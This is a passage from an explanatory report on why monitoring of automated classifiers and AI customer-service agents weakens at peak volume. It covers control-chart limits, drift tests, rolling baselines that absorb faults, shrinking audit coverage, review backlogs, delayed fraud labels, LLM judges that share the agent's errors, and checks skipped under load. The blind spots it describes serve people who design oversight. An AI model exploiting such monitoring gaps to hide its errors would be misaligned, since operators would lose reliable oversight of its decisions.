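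The results also offer rough evidence on whether detection suffers when the inputs shift. Without the extra input, the classifier scored 0.256 in the first Easter week and 0.131 in the second, while the three ordinary weeks ranged from 0.131 to 0.288. On that measure, the holidays made no obvious difference. The AUROC was lowest in the first Easter week, at 0.914, compared with 0.939 to 0.969 in the other four. Five weeks are too few to be conclusive. The data are also eleven years old and include no online purchases or Christmas shopping.

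Two newer fraud studies used benchmark data instead of data from deployed systems. In the Bitcoin transactions examined in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), the share of illicit transactions fell abruptly from about 14% to below 2%. The F1 score, which combines the share of fraud found with the share of alarms that are correct, also fell sharply. The inputs changed only modestly, and the size of that change was weakly related to the score (*r* = −0.23).

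Part of such a collapse would occur even if the classifier treated fraudulent and honest payments exactly as before, because the F1 score falls when fraud becomes rarer. A classifier that catches 70% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments has an F1 score of 0.79 when 14% of payments are fraudulent and 0.64 when 2% are.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detector through four successive periods, over which the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained version reached only 0.22 in the last period. The steepest drop in F1 again coincided with a fall in the fraud rate, though a small one, from 3.49% to 3.13%.

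Hospital data give some support to the idea that a change in a model's inputs can signal a change in its performance. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* grouped the years 2008 to 2019 by the similarity of their inputs, which produced two groups split after 2014. Grouping the same years by how many true cases a model found put the split after 2013. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that change steadily over twelve years are likely to split near the middle.

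### Moderation with fewer reviewers

In spring 2020, YouTube ran short of human reviewers because it had sent many of them home. Normally, software flags videos that may break the rules and reviewers check them, clearing millions in a typical quarter.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let software remove many videos without a human check. It chose the software and knowingly accepted more mistakes on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

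| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |

Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) gives the removal figures, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the appeal figures and the later number of reinstated videos. The earlier number of reinstated videos is 25% of 166,000. YouTube wrote in a post that removals more than doubled, but these totals show an increase by a factor of 1.9.

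Appeals doubled mostly because there were more removals. Owners appealed against almost the same share of them as before. The share of appeals that succeeded also doubled, which is better evidence that accuracy fell. YouTube reversed about 7 of every 1,000 removals in the first quarter and 14 in the second.

The true rate of wrongful removal was probably higher, since most owners never appeal. Owners also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for most removals made without human review. YouTube did not publish an estimate of the harm to owners or of the harm it prevented by removing more videos.

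YouTube had removed the human check that used to catch the removal software's false alarms, and had deliberately set the software to remove videos more readily. Wrongful removals could therefore have risen even if the software was no worse at recognising bad videos. The hypothetical retailer would face a similar choice on its busiest day, when 10,000 cases need a human and the staff are used to 2,000. If it lets the agent settle the other 8,000, the agent will be deciding cases it was set up to hand over to staff.

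At Facebook, by contrast, the shortage of reviewers reduced action on suicide and self-injury content. The company acted on 1.7 million pieces of this content in the first quarter of 2020 and only 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Over the same period, its actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million.

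Guy Rosen, then the Facebook vice-president responsible for this work, attributes the fall to the shortage of reviewers and the rise to better detection software that covered more languages. The company relied heavily on people to judge content about suicide (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). On Instagram, which Facebook also owns, actions in that category recovered from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*).

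The staffing explanation is plausible but incomplete. Facebook's count for suicide and self-injury fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million. The company sent its reviewers home only in March, so much of the fall must have happened before they left.

Facebook's figures count actions but don't show how many were correct. The company also had less information than usual about its mistakes. It often couldn't offer appeals, and it didn't calculate how common nudity and graphic violence were on its platforms because it had prioritized removing content over measuring it.

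### Empty shelves at Instacart

Workers for Instacart, an American grocery service, collect customers' orders from ordinary supermarkets. The company can't see the shelves, so it uses a model to predict whether each item will be in stock. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that from mid-March 2020, customers bought up toilet paper, hand gel and eggs, and the company's measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%.

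Engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks to ten days at most, which gave it fewer but more recent examples. They also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted its settings. By June, its accuracy was back to about 85%.

Instacart later reported in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* that the share of orders that customers or the company cancelled because items were out of stock rose sharply at the start of the pandemic. This is the closest thing to a measure of harm in the retail case, but the company gives no figures for it.

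The account also describes a quicker remedy than retraining. Instacart offers an item for sale only if its predicted chance of being on the shelf is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means customers see fewer products but more often get what they order. Staff can change the threshold immediately, and separately for each retailer, place or type of product, while the model adjusts to the new conditions. The company says the same problem has since recurred on a smaller scale, for example during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

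Instacart's workers marked each item as found or not found while they shopped, so its engineers learned of mistakes almost immediately. Many decision systems lack such fast feedback. Even with it, a ten-day window would be slow to reflect a sales weekend. At the end of Cyber Monday, only five of the ten days would fall on or after Thanksgiving. A week later, three would still come from the sales.

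### From pandemic classifiers to agents at a peak

A retailer knows the date of Black Friday years ahead, so it can update its return rules, hire reviewers and test its agent on last year's requests. Nobody could prepare this way for the events of March 2020, so the failures of that year probably overstate what a well-prepared retailer should expect. Finlayson and colleagues also treat the two situations separately. For seasonal changes such as influenza, they suggest retraining the model or using different models at different times of year. For unexpected events, they suggest switching the model off or retraining it, depending on the cause.

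But a short peak leaves less time to recover. Michigan's sepsis alerts ran for more than three weeks before the hospital stopped them, and Instacart's model had not regained its old accuracy after nearly three months. The days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday would be over before either organisation had finished reacting.

The strain on staff is easier to compare. If a retailer has five times as many conversations and the same number of reviewers, it has as little staff time per case as if it had lost four out of five reviewers on an ordinary day. YouTube's experience is therefore relevant, even though its staff shortage had a different cause. The 2020 cases provide no evidence about overloaded computers. None of the accounts attributes the errors to slow databases, timeouts or fallback models, and the 24 hospitals had fewer patients than usual.

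It is also hard to say how typical these cases are. The Michigan hospital and Instacart attracted attention because something had gone wrong, and organisations whose models kept working had little reason to publish anything. The veterans' score and the Western Australian model are better guides because their long records did not depend on whether they had failed. In both, the ranking held up and only particular numbers were affected.

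A classifier can't be updated with a written announcement, so Instacart's engineers had to wait for new data before their model could learn that toilet paper had run out. A retailer can write a new returns policy into an agent's instructions the same afternoon, though the agent may still misapply it, as the tests of policy-following showed. However, an agent has no single threshold that staff can raise when it starts making mistakes. They have to change its instructions or permissions, and changing the instructions can affect its answers on other subjects.

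Agents also act on their decisions. A false sepsis alert takes up a nurse's time, but the nurse still decides what happens to the patient. YouTube's automatic removals are a closer parallel, because the software acted first and people reviewed a removal only if someone complained. Complaints worked reasonably well as a check there, since the owner of a wrongly removed video had a reason to appeal. They would also reveal refunds that a retailer's agent wrongly refused, but a customer who receives a refund by mistake, or receives it twice, has no such reason to get in touch.

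## Why does monitoring set for ordinary days fail at peak volume?

At peak volume, monitoring set for ordinary days raises alarms over harmless changes and misses serious faults. The false alarms occur because the usual formulas give narrower limits when there are more cases. The faults go unnoticed because auditors check a smaller share of cases, reviewers fall behind, and many mistakes come to light only days or weeks later. Random audits still work, as do simple rules that software applies to every action. Most of this follows from arithmetic, and the evidence from real systems comes mainly from fraud detection.

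### Alarm limits that narrow as volume grows

The hypothetical retailer's agent escalates 10% of its conversations on average. To spot unusual days, staff can use a control chart, which plots the rate each day between an upper and a lower limit. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard formula is

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

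| | Ordinary day | Busiest day |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 points | 0.09 points |
| Alarm limits | 9.36% to 10.64% | 9.72% to 10.28% |

Suppose a storm delays some parcels, more customers than usual ask for a human, and the rate rises to 10.5%. That is within the limits on an ordinary day, but on the busiest day it is more than five standard deviations above the average, so the alarm goes off even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

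The formula comes from the binomial distribution, which treats each conversation as an independent draw with the same 10% chance of escalation. With 100,000 draws, luck alone would hardly move the rate. But the underlying chance varies from day to day with the weather, the weekday and the products on offer, and this variation doesn't shrink when more customers write. If the rate falls between 9% and 11% on 95% of ordinary days, its standard deviation is about 0.5 points, more than twice the binomial figure. The binomial limits would then cause a false alarm on about one ordinary day in five. At 100,000 conversations a day, they would cause false alarms on more than half of days, even if the underlying chance varied no more than usual.

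The binomial formula can set limits that are much too narrow when the numbers are large. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives the weekly share of emergency patients whom NHS hospitals saw within four hours. Over 20 weeks, with about 280,000 patients each, the share ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%. With so many patients, the binomial limits are about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Limits based on the differences between successive weeks suggest nothing unusual happened in any of the 20.

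### Drift tests on large samples

Tests that compare whole distributions have a similar weakness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, could compare today's reply lengths with those in the baseline. For every possible length, it calculates the share of replies in each set that are shorter, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With a very large baseline and the usual 5% significance level, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of replies today. That threshold is 0.96 percentage points for 20,000 replies and 0.43 for 100,000, so a gap of 0.7 points would pass on an ordinary day and raise an alarm on the busiest.

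Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how sample size affects the detection of changes in data. They altered two standard image collections in ten ways, such as adding noise or removing examples of one class, and counted how often various tests detected the change. The best method detected 47% of the changes with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. For small changes alone, it detected 14%, 40% and 54%.

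Detecting more changes is useful only if they matter, and some don't. Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on a set of handwritten digits that had been split, supposedly at random, into training and test images. The tests detected a shift, which the researchers traced partly to the sixes, which leaned slightly further to the right in the training images. The shift didn't harm the classifier. In another experiment, the new images showed objects from angles missing from the training set. The tests detected a shift there too, and the classifier was just as accurate.

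A larger sample doesn't cause more false alarms when nothing at all has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing each day's batch from the same data as the baseline. One detector was the population stability index, which is popular in banking. It sorts values into bins and adds up how far the share in each bin has moved. With 50 records a day it raised an alarm on all 30 days, with 150 on about 12, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on none.

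The index behaves this way because its alarm level is fixed, here at 0.2, whatever the sample size. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average value of about 9/*n*, or 0.18 for 50 records. Singh checked 14 features, so at least one nearly always exceeded 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, which is suspiciously low for 14 separate tests at the 5% level. The published counts are also identical with and without a correction for multiple tests, so the software may have applied the correction both times.

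For the retailer, the index would be noisiest on quiet days. The retailer receives about 20 conversations about gift cards on an ordinary day, and chance alone would give these an average index of 0.45. If gift cards make up 5% of conversations on the busiest day, there are 5,000 of them, and chance adds almost nothing to the index. A team that had learned to ignore the gift-card alarm in October would probably also ignore it in November, when it reflected a real change.

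### Fixed and rolling baselines

A monitor compares each day with a baseline, which companies can either keep fixed or update continually. A fixed baseline can trigger alarms all season even when the agent is working correctly. Suppose the retailer's escalation rate rises from 10% to 12% from Black Friday to the end of January because customers ask for more refund exceptions, which the agent is right to escalate. An alarm set at 11% goes off every day for about nine weeks. If a fault raises the rate to 14% in mid-December, staff can't tell from the alarm, because it was already going off every day.

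AWS's current advice, *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, suggests measuring an agent for two to four weeks to set a baseline, then updating that baseline on a rolling basis, because one frozen at launch "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests a window of a week for agents whose owners change them often, and a month or longer for stable ones. This is sensible for slow changes in normal behaviour, but the advice doesn't discuss seasonal peaks.

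A rolling baseline has the opposite weakness, because a fault that lasts becomes part of it. Suppose the retailer compares each day's escalation rate with the average of the previous 14 days and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than one point. If a fault adds two points to the rate, the baseline rises by one point after seven days. The alarm therefore stops on the eighth day, although the agent is still making the same mistake. When staff later repair the fault, the rate drops well below the new baseline and triggers the alarm again.

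At a peak, the fault becomes part of the baseline even faster if the software pools all conversations from the 14 days instead of averaging the daily rates, because a day with 100,000 conversations then counts five times as much as an ordinary one. If the fault starts on the first of several such days, the alarm lasts only three days.

Gradual faults may never set off an alarm. If the escalation rate rises by 0.1 points a day, it stays about 0.75 points above its 14-day average. After 20 days it has risen by two points, but it has never crossed the threshold of one point above that average.

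### Faults that averages hide

Suppose one conversation in 200 comes from a customer whose account has been stolen. The agent should escalate all of these, but a badly worded new instruction makes it handle them itself. The escalation rate falls from 10% to 9.5%, which is well within the retailer's normal range, yet 500 of these customers get no human help on the busiest day. The binomial limits would catch this fall at peak volume, but they would also flag every harmless change of the same size. Limits wide enough to avoid those false alarms would miss this failure too.

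The misrouting fault at Anthropic was similarly diluted at first, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Even if it had spoiled a quarter of the answers to those requests, the overall error rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. It also overlapped with the company's two other faults, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped when the load-balancing change spread the problem, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change because it seemed routine.

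Charting each type of request separately would reveal the stolen accounts at once, because the escalation rate for that type would fall from 100% to zero. But with 50 types and six measures for each, the retailer would have 300 charts. Three-sigma limits give a false alarm about 0.27% of the time even when the formula fits perfectly, so staff would have to investigate nearly one false alarm a day. Many of the charts would also have poor baselines, because they would contain only a handful of cases on an ordinary day.

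### Checking one case in 100

The retailer's random audit of 1,000 conversations a day covers 5% of the total on an ordinary day but only 1% on the busiest. If a fault affects 0.1% of conversations, the chance that the auditors see no affected conversation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, on both days, because the sample size is the same. But the fault harms 20 customers on the ordinary day and 100 on the busiest.

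The sample does become worse at finding faults that affect a fixed number of people. Suppose a mistake in one product's listing leads the agent to give wrong answers to 20 customers a day, however many customers contact it. On an ordinary day, the auditors have a 63% chance of finding at least one of these conversations. On the busiest day, the 20 are among 100,000 conversations, and the chance falls to 18%.

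An unchanged audit plan that worked in October may therefore be too weak in late November. The company presumably chose 1,000 checks because the harm from an undetected fault seemed acceptable at 20,000 conversations a day. With five times as many customers, the same fault can do five times as much damage before anyone finds it.

### A backlog that outlasts the peak

The retailer's reviewers can settle 2,400 escalated cases a day. On ordinary days they receive 2,000, which leaves room for another 400. If 10,000 cases arrive on the busiest day, 7,600 are still waiting when it ends. Even if volume returns to normal the next morning, clearing them at 400 a day takes 19 days.

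If staff take the oldest cases first, all the cases that arrive during those 19 days also have to wait, which adds about 38,000 delayed customers to the 7,600 in the original backlog. Two such days in a row would take 38 days to clear. If returns keep escalations at 2,400 a day through December, the backlog doesn't shrink. These results depend heavily on the spare capacity, which is a small difference between two large numbers. With 100 spare cases a day instead of 400, recovery from one peak day would take 76 days.

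A dashboard can easily understate the delay because its average wait includes only closed cases. If cases arrive evenly around the clock and reviewers work at a steady pace, the cases closed by midnight on the busiest day have waited nine hours on average, but the last customer in the queue still has more than three days to wait.

The backlog also distorts the audits, because auditors sample only finished conversations. On an ordinary day, 10% of these have gone to a human. On the busiest day, the reviewers finish 2,400 cases and the agent finishes 90,000 alone, so the human share falls to 2.6%. The audited error rate could therefore change just because many of the most difficult cases are missing from the sample.

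Managers may want to move auditors to the queue. If an audit takes as long as a review, dropping the audits for one day clears 1,000 more cases and shortens the recovery by two and a half days. But the retailer would then have no error rate for the day its agent made the most decisions.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studied this conflict in simulations based on three public financial datasets. In them, software could approve or block a payment by itself only when random audits gave enough recent evidence that such decisions were safe. Analysts handled everything else, and the audits used the same staff time. When audits were few, evidence built up slowly and analysts kept more of the ordinary work, but frequent audits also put a heavy load on staff.

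In one of the three data sets, the software settled 81.3% of cases, but the human workload still equalled 43.1% of all cases. By subtraction, audits made up about 24 of those 43 percentage points, more than the cases left to analysts. According to the paper, an audit also takes up staff time immediately, but its benefit comes later if the true outcome is known only after a delay. A retailer that doubles its audits on Black Friday may lengthen its queue that day and not learn the results until mid-December.

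### Mistakes that surface later

Companies that screen card payments have measured label delay for years. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), a real detection system blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

A delay like this can make a surge in fraud look like an improvement. Suppose fraud rises from 1% to 3% of the retailer's refund claims on the busiest day, and staff discover it as quickly as in the card data. After one day they have found about 30% of the fraudulent claims, so the recorded rate is about 0.9%. A monitor that compares this with October's fully investigated rate of 1% shows slightly less fraud than usual. Refund fraud may take more or less time to discover than card fraud, but any comparison between a recent day and a fully investigated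 one has this bias.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, describe how little a fraud team knows at first. Their data from European cardholders contained about 160,000 transactions a day, of which 304 were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day by phoning cardholders, and that all other outcomes became known after seven days. With the best version of the software, about 70 of the 100 alerts were correct. The team would quickly learn of about 70 of the day's 304 frauds and wait a week to learn of the rest.

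Old outcomes were also less useful than recent ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the latest 700 checked payments and another on roughly 2.6 million older payments from a 16-day period. The first classifier's alerts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the second. The researchers attribute the difference to the age of the older data, though the checked payments also resembled the suspicious ones the classifier had to rank.

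The same study contains rare evidence of a seasonal effect. In data from September 2013 to January 2014, the share of correct alerts dropped substantially in December. The researchers suggest that cardholders had changed their behaviour before Christmas. The result comes from a single year, and it may partly reflect fewer frauds that month, because a team that always checks the 100 most suspicious payments would then find fewer frauds among them. By contrast, Lucas and colleagues found no obvious loss of accuracy in shop payments during the Easter holidays.

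*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), a later study of more than 75 million online payments, points out that the checked cases are also unrepresentative. Investigators see the payments that the software rates as most suspicious, so more than half of those they check can be fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. The retailer's reviewers have the same problem. They see only the cases that the agent escalated, so they miss the errors it made with confidence.

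Companies often try to bridge the delay by watching the inputs, expecting a change in customers' requests to give early warning of mistakes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 online payments, adding artificial changes and hiding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the right answers.

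An agent's behaviour depends on its inputs, so if these stay the same, its refund and escalation rates do too, even when the correct behaviour has changed. For example, if a retailer extends its returns period but the agent's inputs don't change, the agent refuses as many returns as before, and every chart looks normal until someone compares a refusal with the new policy.

Deng gives a general proof that past outcomes can't guarantee the current error rate. Two worlds could have identical known outcomes even if every recent automatic decision was right in one and wrong in the other. No calculation based on those outcomes can distinguish the two worlds, so a company has to assume something about how fast the error rate can change. Deng's method makes this assumption explicit by adding a safety margin for each day of the evidence's age.

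At a peak, the retailer's assumption about how fast its error rate can rise is likely to be wrong. Suppose it assumes a rise of at most 0.05 points a day, and its audit results are on average ten days old. If the rate actually rises by 0.3 points a day, the true limit on the error rate is up to 2.5 points higher than the one the retailer thinks it has guaranteed.

### Lost logs and overloaded judges

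Peak volume can overload the monitoring system too. If it drops a fifth of its log records at random, the counts are too low but the rates are still about right. Losses are more harmful if they depend on what went wrong. Suppose 10% of conversations run into a timeout on the busiest day, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong but only 2% of the others. The true error rate is 2.8%, but if the log loses every conversation with a timeout, the recorded rate is 2%. Auditors who draw their sample from that log can't correct the figure, because the sample can't include the missing conversations.

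Many companies also use an automated judge, a language model that grades the agent's conversations. A judge can read all 100,000 conversations, which no human team could do. But if it runs on the same servers as the agent, it slows down when the agent does. Operators short of capacity have a good reason to pause the judge first, because no customer is waiting for its grades.

Switching the judge to a smaller fallback model can cause a false alarm even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the agent is wrong in 1.7% of conversations. The usual judge misses 10% of the wrong answers and marks 1% of the right ones as wrong, so the measured error rate is 2.5%. The fallback misses 30% of the wrong answers and marks 3% of the right ones as wrong, which raises the measured rate to 4.1%. Staff would see the error rate jump during the busiest hour and start looking for a fault in the agent.

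The judge and the agent can also make the same mistake. If both use the old returns policy, the judge will approve every refusal that the extended returns period should have prevented. If a quarter of the 40,000 refund exceptions on the busiest day depend on the extension, the judge will approve 10,000 wrong decisions. Adding computing capacity or checking a larger sample wouldn't help.

### What still works at high volume

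A random sample of fixed size estimates the error rate about as precisely at peak volume as on an ordinary day, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of cases checked. If the agent gets 1.7% of conversations wrong, 1,000 checks give a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points, whether the sample comes from 20,000 conversations on an ordinary day or 100,000 on the busiest. The estimated number of wrong answers does become less precise, with a margin of about 160 on the ordinary day and 800 on the busiest. These estimates are reliable only if the auditors have time to check carefully and the sample includes conversations that the log would otherwise lose.

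Higher volume can even reveal some faults sooner. A two-point jump in the escalation rate crosses the binomial limits after about 2,000 conversations, which takes nearly two and a half hours on an ordinary day and half an hour on the busiest. Complaints also build up faster. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 and one affected customer in 20 complains, the retailer receives one complaint a day in October and five on the busiest day. Five similar complaints within hours are much easier to recognise as a pattern than five spread over a working week, provided someone has time to read them.

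Hard rules that software checks on every action don't depend on samples, baselines or averages. For example, software can refuse any refund that would take the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid. Payment companies have long used such rules. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe blocking rules that run on every payment request before a bank authorises it, while a slower statistical model checks for suspicious payments afterwards. Investigators write the rules by hand, and the rules must be quick to compute and raise very few false alarms.

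The same approach can catch some faults in the model itself. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to questions in English. Software can check every reply for this at any volume, and the company has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. But rules only catch the mistakes their authors thought of, so checks on characters or amounts would miss a polite refusal based on last month's returns policy.

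Precision matters more as volume grows. A rule that wrongly stops the agent in one conversation in 1,000 sends reviewers 20 extra cases on an ordinary day and 100 on the busiest day, when the reviewers already have thousands waiting.

The rules also need computing capacity. To check a refund against the amount paid, the software has to read the order database, which may be the company's slowest system on the evening of Cyber Monday. If the database doesn't answer in time, the software can wait, refuse the refund or let it through unchecked. Engineers who chose the last option to keep replies fast may find that the software checked every refund in October and hardly any during the peak.

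## How can a monitor tell an expected seasonal change from a fault?

A monitor needs an estimate of how a healthy agent would behave at a peak, based on earlier peaks and on baseline error rates adjusted to the new request mix. The alarm limits must allow for normal variation between days, and staff need tests that they can check at any moment. These methods can show that a change is unexpected, but they seldom identify its cause. Sending the same test requests before and during the peak helps identify the cause, because it shows whether the system itself has changed. Most of the evidence comes from disease surveillance, hospital statistics and tests on classifiers.

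### Comparing a peak with earlier peaks

Disease surveillance has long had to allow for seasons, because a number of flu cases that is normal in January would be alarming in July. The public health agency for England and Wales used the Farrington method for more than twenty years. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) describes and tests this method.

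To judge this week's count, the method looks back five years and takes seven weeks from each, centred on the same time of year. It estimates the expected count from these weeks, with a long-term trend if the data support one. Unusually high weeks get less weight because they may be past outbreaks. The method then sets a threshold that the count would exceed only about 0.5% of the time without an outbreak, and calculates a score:

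(count − expected count) / (threshold − expected count)

A score of 1 or more flags the disease for investigation. If the agency expects 40 cases and the threshold is 60, a week with 70 cases scores 1.5.

The original method raised too many false alarms, mainly because it used too few weeks and gave too little weight to those with high counts. Noufaily and colleagues revised it in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) to reduce false alarms while keeping good power to detect outbreaks. The revised method uses every week of the five years and estimates the seasonal pattern from them.

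Enki and colleagues compared the original with two variants of the revision on 959 diseases. They split about 20 years of real counts into ordinary cases and apparent outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and recombined the two series, so they knew where the outbreaks were. The original had a false-positive rate of 1.63%, compared with 0.76% and 0.87% for the variants. It also detected slightly more outbreaks, 57% against 51% and 53%. For outbreaks lasting only one week, the detection rate was about 50%.

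A retailer couldn't use the original method unchanged. Suppose its escalation rate is 12% in the week of Black Friday and 10% in the three weeks on either side. The seven-week average is 10.3%, so the peak could look abnormal every year. Giving high weeks less weight makes this worse, because it discounts past peaks as if they were outbreaks. It would be better to compare each day with the same day of earlier peaks, counted from Thanksgiving because its date varies between 22 and 28 November. Daily comparisons are less tested in disease surveillance, where most evaluations used weekly data, according to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*.

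The larger difficulty is that a retailer has few past peaks. If the rate at a healthy peak varies from year to year with a standard deviation *s*, estimated from *n* past peaks, the 95% range for the next one is

average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and grows quickly when *n* is small. With *s* at 0.5 points, the ranges are as follows.

| Past peaks | Range around their average |
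|---|---|
| 2 | ±7.8 points |
| 3 | ±2.5 points |
| 5 | ±1.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.2 points |

A range estimated from two past peaks is so wide that almost any escalation rate falls within it. With only one past peak, the retailer can't estimate the variation between peaks at all. More peaks would help only if the agent stayed similar, and a record from five years ago would come from a different model or a human team.

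Past faults can also become part of the baseline. Suppose the escalation rate was 12% at two peaks and a fault raised it to 16% at a third. The average becomes 13.3%, and the expected range runs from about 2% to 25%, so the monitor would miss a repeat of the same fault. The retailer can avoid this by recording incidents and leaving the affected hours out of the baseline.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, gives two pieces of advice that are hard to follow with a single baseline. Its *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting data from peak and off-peak periods and across seasonal variations. For agents, AWS recommends the two-to-four-week baseline and rolling updates described earlier. A four-week baseline from September contains no peak, and a weekly window drops last November's peak long before the next one. A single baseline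 covering both periods would need limits wide enough for a normal 12% in November, so it would also accept a faulty 12% in June.

The retailer could keep a rolling baseline for ordinary days and a separate, fixed one for peaks, and decide in advance when to switch between them. AWS also advises checking anomalies against deployment times. If the escalation rate jumps ten minutes after someone edits the agent's instructions, the edit is a more likely cause than the season. Timing helps less when overload causes the fault, because the fault then rises and falls with customer traffic.

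### Adjusting for the request mix

Even without data from a past peak, the retailer can calculate the error rate to expect from the new request mix. It multiplies the agent's baseline error rate on each type of request by that type's share of requests at the peak, then adds the results. In the earlier example, 60% of requests on the busiest day are order-status questions and 40% are refund exceptions, so the expected error rate is 3.8%.

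If auditors observe an error rate of 5.0%, the change in the mix of requests explains the rise from 1.7% to 3.8%, but not the other 1.2 points. At 100,000 conversations a day, those points amount to 1,200 extra wrong answers daily. The error rate on refund exceptions may have risen from 8% to 11%, or the rate on order-status questions from 1% to 3%. The cause could be a fault or harder requests.

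The gap could also be due to chance. If the 5.0% comes from 1,000 audited conversations and the baseline from 30 days of ordinary audits, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap. A second day with the same result would reduce the margin to about 1.0 point, making the gap statistically significant.

The adjustment also depends on sorting conversations correctly. Suppose the software labels a tenth of all refund exceptions as order-status questions, both in October and at the peak. The baseline rate for order-status questions then appears to be 1.08%, and the expected rate at the peak is 3.6%. The true rate at the peak would be 3.8% without any fault, so 0.2 percentage points of the mix effect look like a fault. New types of request have no baseline rate, so the retailer should report them separately.

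### Auditing each type of request

The retailer can reduce the role of chance with a stratified audit, in which staff draw a separate random sample from each type of request. If they divide 1,000 checks in proportion to volume on the busiest day, 600 go to order-status questions and 400 to refund exceptions.

A different division gives a more precise overall error rate. Nearly all order-status answers are right, so each extra check on them adds little information. For a type with share *w* and error rate *r*, the best number of checks is proportional to

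*w* × √(*r*(1 − *r*))

This is 0.0597 for order-status questions and 0.1085 for refund exceptions, so the optimal allocation is 355 and 645 checks, respectively. The margin of error on the overall rate falls from 1.17 to 1.04 percentage points. Auditors would need about 1,250 checks to get the same precision from proportional allocation.

For refund exceptions alone, the margin falls from 2.7 to 2.1 points. If the auditors had kept the ordinary day's split of 900 order-status questions and 100 refund exceptions, that margin would be 5.3 points, and a rise from 8% to 11% would be very hard to detect. The margin for order-status questions rises slightly, from 0.8 to 1.0 points.

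The auditors must then weight each type's error rate by its share of all conversations. If the agent performs as it did in October, the 1,000 checks will contain about 55 errors, or 5.5%, because the sample has so many refund exceptions. Someone who compares this raw figure with the expected 3.8% will report a fault that doesn't exist.

The optimal allocation also relies on October's error rates, which may no longer hold. A type that was nearly error-free in October gets few checks, even if its error rate has since risen. Setting a minimum number of checks for every type, including new ones, limits this risk. If a type's error rate is 5%, 50 checks give auditors a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

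### When the mix doesn't fit into categories

Many differences between ordinary and peak requests don't fit into distinct types. Customers may order more expensive goods, write later in the evening or have newer accounts, and all of these can change gradually. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) extends mix adjustment to such cases. Staff name a context that may change, and the method raises an alarm only if the data change in a way that the context doesn't explain.

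For an agent, the procedure would be:

1. Staff choose the context, such as the request type and order value, and the behaviour to compare, such as the length of the reply and the action taken.
2. Software trains a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a case comes from the peak instead of the baseline.
3. For a sample of the peak contexts, the software compares baseline and peak behaviour in cases with similar contexts. It averages these differences, so contexts that are common at the peak count most.
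4. The software randomly relabels every case as baseline or peak, using the probabilities from step 2, and recalculates the average difference. It repeats this many times. If few of the relabelled sets show a difference as large as the real one, the changed context is unlikely to explain it.

The random labels in the last step preserve the link between context and period. For example, expensive orders are still more likely to get the peak label, so a change in the mix of order values doesn't count as drift. Ordinary tests break this link because they shuffle the labels without regard to context.

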